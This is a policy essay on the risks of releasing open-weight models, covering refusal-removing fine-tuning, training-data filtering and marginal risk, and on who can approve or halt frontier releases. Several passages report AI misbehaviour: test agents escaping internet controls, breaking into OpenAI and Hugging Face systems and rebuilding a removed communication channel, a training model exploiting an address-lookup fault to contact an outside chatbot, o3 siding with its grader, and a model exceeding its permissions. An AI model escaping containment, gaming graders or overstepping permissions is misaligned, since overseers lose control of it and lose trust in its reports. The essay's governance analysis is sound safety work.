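Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not enough money to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero and hardly affected its general ability. They then trained it further for biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking.

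| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, then available only as a hosted model | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three; about equal on average in outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Existing open models | Generally the most capable; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 in outside tests | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline; it solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

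Much of the gain in biology came from giving the model a browser and removing its refusals. Extra training in hacking made little difference, because the model mostly failed at general skills that OpenAI had already trained extensively, such as managing its time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field.

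This was a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, the measure developers had usually reported. OpenAI used its own best training methods, so few attackers in 2025 could have done better. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also did not retrain the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

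Their description of the attacker covers skill and money but not how long the attacker can keep trying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers specify this and five other attributes before they begin testing. Patience is especially important for published weights, because the attacker can wait for better training methods.

As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in other ways, such as merging it with another or removing parts of it.

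A lab can prepare for an open release by first hosting a fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain the model without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a lab doing this would not want to restrict what data customers train on, so that it could observe realistic misuse. This exposes the public to some of the danger early, but the lab can still shut the service down.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

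Retraining quickly restores an ability when the model already has the underlying knowledge, so developers have tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One model learned from the full text collection. For another, the team removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the collection. A milder version used a second AI system to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had caught.

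The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but had much less knowledge of hazardous biology. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid those added safeguards but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

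However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example in a scientific paper. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, the attacker could read it without the model. That is a fair point about facts, but a capable model may also help someone understand and apply what they find.

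Later work has confirmed that filtering works better than removing knowledge afterwards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models, though these are far larger than any model in the experiment.

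The factor of 7,000 describes a model that keeps learning from filtered data. An attacker would instead supply the missing data, and so wouldn't need 7,000 times the original computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what this would cost for specialised biology models. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins but about as good with other proteins. Larger models lost more performance. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored it, for no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. By a standard estimate of training compute, that fine-tuning used less than half a percent of the computing power of the original training.

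Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting that data to be harder, since the harmless biology material they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. The missing data are much easier to collect when they are in public databases, and attackers could do without them once someone publishes a retrained copy of the model.

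In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to raise the cost. They filtered out medical text and repeatedly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting it. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed with filtering alone. If the same factor held for *Deep Ignorance*, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, still a thousandth of the smallest budget that OpenAI assumed.

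Filtering can also fail altogether. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because a model trained without any material on software attacks would also be less useful to the people who defend against them.

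Another technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of the model's parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them later. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run could then produce two models, and the lab could host the complete one for trusted users. The lab might publish the reduced one, but it would first need to test that model by retraining it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

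### Marginal risk, and how small steps add up

Marginal risk is the harm people expect if the lab releases the model, minus the harm they expect if it doesn't. Suppose N people a year attempt an attack that would cause harm H. If each has a chance p₀ of succeeding with existing tools and p₁ once the new model is available, then

marginal risk per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers with existing tools succeed about once a century between them. If a new open model raises each attacker's chance of success by a fifth, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 1.2 per century, so the marginal risk is 0.2 successful attacks per century. A lab could reasonably say that this is small and that many people would benefit from the model.

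The next lab can say the same, because the last release is now one of the existing tools. If each release raises the attackers' chances by another fifth, the total grows like compound interest:

| Release | Successful attacks expected per century | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 1.0 | | |
| First | 1.2 | 20% | 20% |
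| Second | 1.4 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 1.7 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 20% | 107% |
| Tenth | 6.2 | 20% | 519% |

If governments had decided to tolerate one successful attack every fifty years, the fourth release would exceed their limit, although it would look no worse than the first. With a release every three months, this would take a year. Withdrawing the models would not then reduce the danger, which would fall only if defences improved, for example because companies had fixed their software.

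OpenAI's test illustrates how such a sequence can begin. After asking whether gpt-oss could reach High capability, OpenAI asked whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged the marginal risk small. But gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by 3 to 5 points in the outside tests, which raises the baseline against which the next developer can compare its own model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels without any obvious jump.

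A lab can guard against it by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as the latest one, and by setting an absolute limit that no comparison can override. The fixed baseline could be what attackers were able to do on a particular date, with an estimate of how much defences have improved since then.

Labs also need to agree on what belongs in the baseline. Wallace and colleagues included a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by bypassing a hosted model's safeguards. That is reasonable when the concern is a single dangerous answer, but an attacker using a hosted model can still lose the account, while one who has the weights can keep working for years. A lab that assumes attackers already have every hosted model will underestimate how much publishing weights helps them.

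### How far behind open models are

The threat-actor paper, from June 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Maiwald and colleagues wrote in October that open models offer a frontier model's dual-use abilities after a few months. The gap seems to have narrowed since 2024, when Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. These estimates are averages over general tests, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be much longer or shorter.

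For a pooled lab with competitors, withholding weights can protect people only until comparable open models appear. If that will take nine months, the lab can use the time to help defenders find flaws and prepare. Publishing immediately would take that time away from everyone. After the nine months, publishing its own model would add less risk, provided the open models are as capable after retraining.

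A lab with a monopoly has no such deadline. Its own last release sets the baseline, so a marginal-risk argument would help it little, and it would need to rely on an absolute limit.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders should be able to check a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues note that independent researchers can test an open model with the same tools attackers would use. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. Such work may also uncover faults in hosted models of similar design.

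Open weights also make users less dependent on a few owners. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected when Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. A company can build a service on such a model without a competitor's permission. Defenders can use it to search confidential software without sending the code to anyone.

The economic evidence is thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. It infers a benefit from research on open-source software, which one study projects will contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run. Unlike most open-weight models, open-source software comes with everything needed to understand and rebuild it, so the comparison may overstate the models' benefit.

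Publishing weights may also spread power less widely than supporters hope. The largest models need expensive hardware, so companies and governments with data centres gain the most. If thousands of products use the same few open models, they share the same flaws, and Tse and colleagues warn that this could make many of them fail together. Users would no longer depend on a host, but they would still depend on whoever trained the original model.

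In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders would get the model at the same time. The threat-actor paper observes that an attacker needs only one successful method while a defender has to guard against all of them, and it cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than volunteers could fix them, so this is a serious objection to publishing the weights of such a model immediately. The objection is weaker for a model that defenders have already used for a year.

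Many of the benefits don't require the newest model or a public download. Vetted researchers can study the internals of a frontier model in a secure facility, and a translation service may work well with last year's open model. But users who want independence from the lab need a copy that the lab cannot take away. A lab deciding whether to release the weights should therefore ask which users need such a copy of this particular model.

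### Matching openness to the evidence

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of openness that depend on how well a developer has demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not qualify for any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

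Verified downloads could follow the example of UK Biobank and dbGaP, which give approved scientists access to sensitive medical and genetic data under security rules. Weights would be a more tempting target than most medical records, and one careless laboratory could leak them to the public. A sandbox is the safer choice when it gives researchers enough access for their work, including the model's activations and the ability to fine-tune it.

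The tiers need shared thresholds, which developers did not have in 2025. Anthropic had applied extra protection to Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but developers had no common test for comparing the two. Licence terms can't replace shared thresholds. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

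The choice of tier would be harder for the European lab that the same think tank proposes, because licence income would give it a reason to place a model in a more open tier than the evidence supports. The lab could reduce the temptation by setting the tests and thresholds before negotiating any licences, and by licensing hosted access or narrower models whenever customers don't need the full weights. It could also move a model to a more open tier later, once defenders have had time to prepare and the lab has learned more from hosting it.

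### Conditions for each kind of transfer

Before it lets verified researchers download a model, a lab should be able to confirm that:

- the research needs a local copy, and the lab has explained why a sandbox would not be enough;
- the researchers' institution has passed a security test against the thieves most likely to want the weights;
- each copy carries its own mark, and the agreement names everyone who may use it and the date by which they must delete it;
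- the harm from a leak would be acceptable, because the lab cannot verify that every copy is gone.

For a licensed company or public agency that will run the model for others, the lab should require that:

- the holder protects the weights at least as well as the lab does, and an outside team has tried to steal a dummy file from it;
- the holder runs its own vetting, filters and monitoring, and has passed the same staged-misuse tests as the lab;
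- inspectors can examine the computers and fine-tuning records, and the holder tests every altered version before using it;
- the lab has calculated the chance of a leak across all holders together, and refuses new ones when the total exceeds a limit set in advance;
- the holder has agreed to penalties that matter to it, such as losing access to chips or to later models.

An open-weight release should wait until:

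- the lab has hosted the same version widely, including for fine-tuning, without finding a fault serious enough to justify a recall;
- an independent team with a stated budget has retrained the model for each serious kind of misuse, with its refusals removed and the best available tools;
- the most dangerous version that team produced stays below an absolute limit, with a margin for at least two years of better training methods;
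- the lab gives data filtering credit only for the cost it adds to an attack, including the cost of obtaining the missing data;
- the lab has compared the model with a fixed baseline as well as with the newest open models;
- defenders have had time to use the model and fix the most serious problems it found;
- the lab has identified benefits that hosted access, a licensed copy or an older open model could not provide.

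## Who approves frontier releases today

In the United States and the European Union, the company that built a frontier model decides whether to release it, and no law requires outside approval first. Governments can still intervene, as the US government did in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

### OpenAI's reviews and pauses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

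During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff then use the model in their normal work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, so before staff use begins, it tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it. Before a public release, it runs more tests, publishes the results in a system card and reviews alerts from the period of staff use again. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

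Executives make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". The framework gives the group no power to block a release. A board committee oversees the decisions.

The framework sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines the levels, runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached them. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it released the model the following week. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without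 a person guiding each step.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was by then already rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. A company may have good reasons to revise its rules when a model exposes a gap in them. But outsiders can't tell whether the new rules are stricter or easier to pass unless the company explains each change and reports the model's results under both versions.

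OpenAI has paused work on its models several times in 2026. In July, agents in its cybersecurity tests got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 20 September, a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

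No law required these pauses, and they set OpenAI back against its competitors, so they are good evidence that people inside the company can halt work, as is the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But in each case OpenAI's leaders agreed that something was wrong, and nobody has yet seen what happens when outsiders want a halt and the leaders don't.

In late September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. Its disclosure policy is also voluntary. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if staff disagree, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which also advises on releases.

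### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026), and had paused the general release of new frontier models. The purpose, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause is to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse have improved.

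This applies to new models, so Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale. The term "general release" also seems to allow giving new models to vetted users, as in Project Glasswing. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The delay gives staff some time to find problems before they use the model to help build its successor.

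Anthropic itself will decide when the filters are good enough, as it did before releasing Fable 5 in June. It could make this pause easier to check by announcing in advance what score the filters must reach and letting an outside team test them.

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. To address the problem, Amodei proposed letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun to do this.

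OpenAI made the same commitment and started in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of findings. These evaluators should learn much more than a tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks, because they can ask staff why the lab left out a test. But finding a problem doesn't give them the power to hold back a release.

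### A voluntary order and an unpublished framework

US government testing began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. In May 2026 the government added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump made the arrangement more formal on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the steps of the review that the order sets up. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, leads other agencies in creating a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier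 AI*). If the model is covered, the developer may give the government up to 30 days to examine it before "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

A developer can decline to take part. The order also includes a disclaimer that it does not create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The order left that definition to the agencies.

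The agencies finished the framework on time at the start of August. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House briefed selected companies the next day and had no plans to publish the text (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Even after the briefing, companies didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the rules.

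The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The Many Open Questions* in the legal journal Lawfare. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and explains why at greater length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

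Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because any company asked to delay a model now knows what happened to Anthropic. Some people on the right agree. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order set up a preapproval system that was involuntary in practice. OpenAI complied but objected to making government vetting of a model's first users permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

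The government would have a weak legal basis for enforcing the framework directly. Just Security, another legal journal, notes that the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory permits, and expects the courts to block any attempt to demand them. That doesn't refute Conner, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic rather than the order, and the courts have nothing to rule on when a company agrees to a request.

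Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and even that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a power without published rules or limits. Under a secret framework, an administration could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other. Conner wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An administration acting in good faith would lose little under such a law, because it could still stop a release first and defend the decision afterwards.

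### Europe, China and the Paris Call

The European Commission has clearer legal powers than the American reviewers. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, 2026). A developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model. The Commission can step in later, and its restrictions apply only in the EU.

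The break-ins of 2026 may become the first serious test. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The argument looks stronger for OpenAI, whose break-in mainly involved a research model that it never planned to release. Most of Anthropic's incidents involved versions of models that customers also received. OpenAI already applies part of its legal compliance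 process to unreleased models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU's rules and a Californian law, covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight.

If the exemption is broad, a lab that shares only results could run a dangerous model for years, publish its proofs and drug candidates in Europe, and never come under these powers. The American review has a similar gap. Its 30-day period comes before a developer shares a model with partners, so it doesn't apply to a lab that keeps its model to itself.

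China's proposed rules focus on technology leaving the country. A draft of 16 October would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. Officials could therefore stop a company from installing its model in a foreign data centre while foreigners kept using the same model hosted in China.

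That distinction makes sense for a government worried about losing control of the weights, but it does not limit what a hosted model helps people do. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and lists preventing misuse among its aims. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

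The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, deals more directly with safety but has less force. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", so a company could skip a test it considered inappropriate without breaking the promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

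### Who can actually stop a release

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test all these arrangements. They distinguish technical control, where someone could monitor or stop an AI system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to do so. They ask who inside an organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when developers build AI faster than anyone can check it.

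They think a good answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never tested its stop should say so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The authors also acknowledge that theory can't establish that their measures will work. The questions are still useful because a company can't answer them with a general promise to be careful.

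OpenAI does well on technical control. Its new control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, however researchers wrote their programs. But someone must first give the order. In the incident of 20 September, monitoring detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI is weaker on institutional control, since the framework assigns the decision to "leadership" and not to a person who would have to explain it afterwards.

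The position outside the companies varies a good deal:

| Who | What they see | What they can refuse | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders | Whatever their staff find | Training, staff use or release | System cards, and the incidents the company discloses |
| Embedded evaluators | What the company's agreement lets them see | Their approval, but not the release | Their findings, on terms agreed with the company |
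| US agencies under the order | Models that developers submit, for up to 30 days | Nothing | Little, because the benchmark is classified and the agencies briefed companies in private |
| US Commerce Department | Whatever companies or other agencies pass on | Foreign access, through export controls | In June, mostly what Anthropic announced |
| European Commission | Models and information that it requests | Access to the EU market | Formal proceedings; the press reported its earlier questions |
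| China's commerce ministry, under the draft | Applications to export listed technologies | The export | The list of technologies |

Only a company's leaders can stop a release everywhere and in advance. The Commerce Department has shown it can stop a release in practice, although its June order formally covered only foreign nationals. The European Commission could keep a model out of Europe. The Paris Call gives its signatories no new power to refuse a release, so the table omits them.

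Embedded evaluators are the people most likely to notice a problem that a company's leaders have missed or played down, but they have no power to act on it. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find a lab that had said who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI's dispute procedure, which came a month later, would change this only if it could delay a release during a dispute.

Whether outsiders would learn of a refusal depends on whether the company had announced the model. Customers noticed immediately when Fable 5 disappeared. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the story leaked and OpenAI confirmed it. If officials privately asked a company to hold back a model that nobody had heard of, the public would have no reason to ask questions. The public would also have no reason to ask questions if executives approved a dangerous model over their advisers' objections,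 unless someone leaked the advice or the company published it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record every major decision before acting on it. The record would include who made the decision, who objected and why, and whether the company could still undo it. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary with the decision-maker's name but not the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it later. A company could begin publishing these summaries now, without a treaty or a new law, and without revealing how it trains its models.

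### Criticisms and the replies to them

The obvious criticism of company approval is that the people who approve a model have a conflict of interest, because they also answer for the company's revenue and choose which outsiders to let in. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei also used as a template. A bank doesn't pay its supervisors directly and can't dismiss them. Supervisors can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk and a pass lacks both this independence and these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane the regulator let Boeing check itself before two crashes killed 346 people.

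Defenders of the companies can point to what they have given up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Amodei argues that careful companies start a "Race to the Top", because good engineers prefer to work for them and competitors then copy their practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company speeds up the race to superintelligence to set the example.

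Outside researchers who depend on a company for access can still publish unwelcome findings. For example, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on the study that found o3 became more likely to side with its grader as training went on. This is some reason to expect embedded evaluators to be honest, but it is weaker evidence of how they would act if a billion-dollar launch depended on their answer and the company could replace them before the next one.

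Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement. Evaluators would be paid from a fund that all participating labs support, and a supervisor could stop only a short published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. The companies could agree to this by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a lab might withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive, so they want legislation to follow. A supervisor might also fail to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest measures, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

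Amodei also wants legislation. The five principles he proposes include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Under his plan, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The plan would reduce the disadvantage a careful company now accepts when its rivals don't slow down. A law would still need to state who can stop a release, since a company could test a model as required and then release it even if it did badly.

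Secrecy is better justified for the American benchmark. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government fears. Publishing the procedure carries neither risk. The government could disclose who designates a model, how long reviewers have, what happens if a company disagrees, and how many models it has reviewed, without revealing any test questions. This follows the general rule from Rosenbacke and colleagues that a record's content may be classified but its existence never should be.

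The order's scope is also narrow. It covers models based on their skill in cyber operations, so one that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful with biological viruses might never qualify. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model exceeds its permissions, the fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives the best defence of starting with hacking. Any compulsory review would have to be built on a benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the Biden administration's 2023 order did not create one. Hacking is also where Mythos Preview had just shown an unusual jump. These reasons justify starting with hacking, as long as the government adds biology and loss of control before it treats a completed review as a sign that a model is safe.

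Government reviewers may also have too little time. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite OpenAI's own incident, in which engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. People with full access to the systems therefore needed about two months, twice as long as government reviewers get. The agents had also rebuilt their means of communicating within days after staff removed it, so a reviewer who had seen staff's first fix might have reported that the problem was solved.

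The paper proposes publishing two numbers for each new model, the time it took to build and the time an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. If a lab finishes a model every three months and one team needs five months for each review, then after a year the lab will have built four models and the team will have completed two reviews. The lab will have trained the fourth model without knowing everything that was wrong with the second. The paper calls this growing backlog "review debt". It doesn't claim that any particular ratio between the two numbers is safe, because a slow review can still miss a danger.

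Those who prefer short reviews reply that delay also does harm. RANE warns that the American restrictions could slow US innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage. This is a good argument against making every model wait for a fixed period, but it is less persuasive against starting the review earlier. Embedded evaluators could examine a model during training and while the company's staff use it, leaving the 30 days before release for problems they had not yet resolved. If serious problems remained at the end, somebody outside the company would need the authority to extend the deadline.

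## Who would decide in an international lab

When a company's staff disagree about a release, the chief executive can decide. An international lab has several owners with different interests, so its founding agreement has to say who decides. The candidates are the lab's scientists, a technical board whose decisions bind the lab, the member states voting together, and an international regulator separate from the lab. Whoever decides should understand the evidence, have little to gain from a wrong answer, have some right to act for the people affected, and be able to act in time.

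### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's scientists | Highest, since they know the model | Weak; their careers depend on the project | Weak; no public body chose them | Hours |
| A technical board | High, if its members can take a safety case apart | Good, if the lab can't appoint or dismiss them | Moderate; it comes from the governments that appoint them | Days or weeks |
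| Member states, by vote | Low; they rely on advisers | Free of the lab's staff, but each has money and power at stake | Strong for their own citizens, weak for everyone else | Weeks or months |
| A separate regulator | Moderate until it has its own testers | Good at first; it may come to depend on the lab for information | Potentially the widest, if more states join it than own the lab | Probably months |

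The scientists who built a model will often be the first to notice that something is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a single US government project, would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, stop a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the halt and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power with a cord that stops the production line.

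Stopping a run by mistake delays the project by a few hours. A mistaken release can do far more harm, and the scientists could be biased in judging one because they have spent years on the model and their next job may depend on its success. They may also disagree with each other, so the advice a government gets depends on which scientists it asks. In 1945 a panel of four Manhattan Project physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the US president on nuclear energy. The panel supported using the bomb against Japan. Many other scientists on the project disagreed, and some of them said so in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition.

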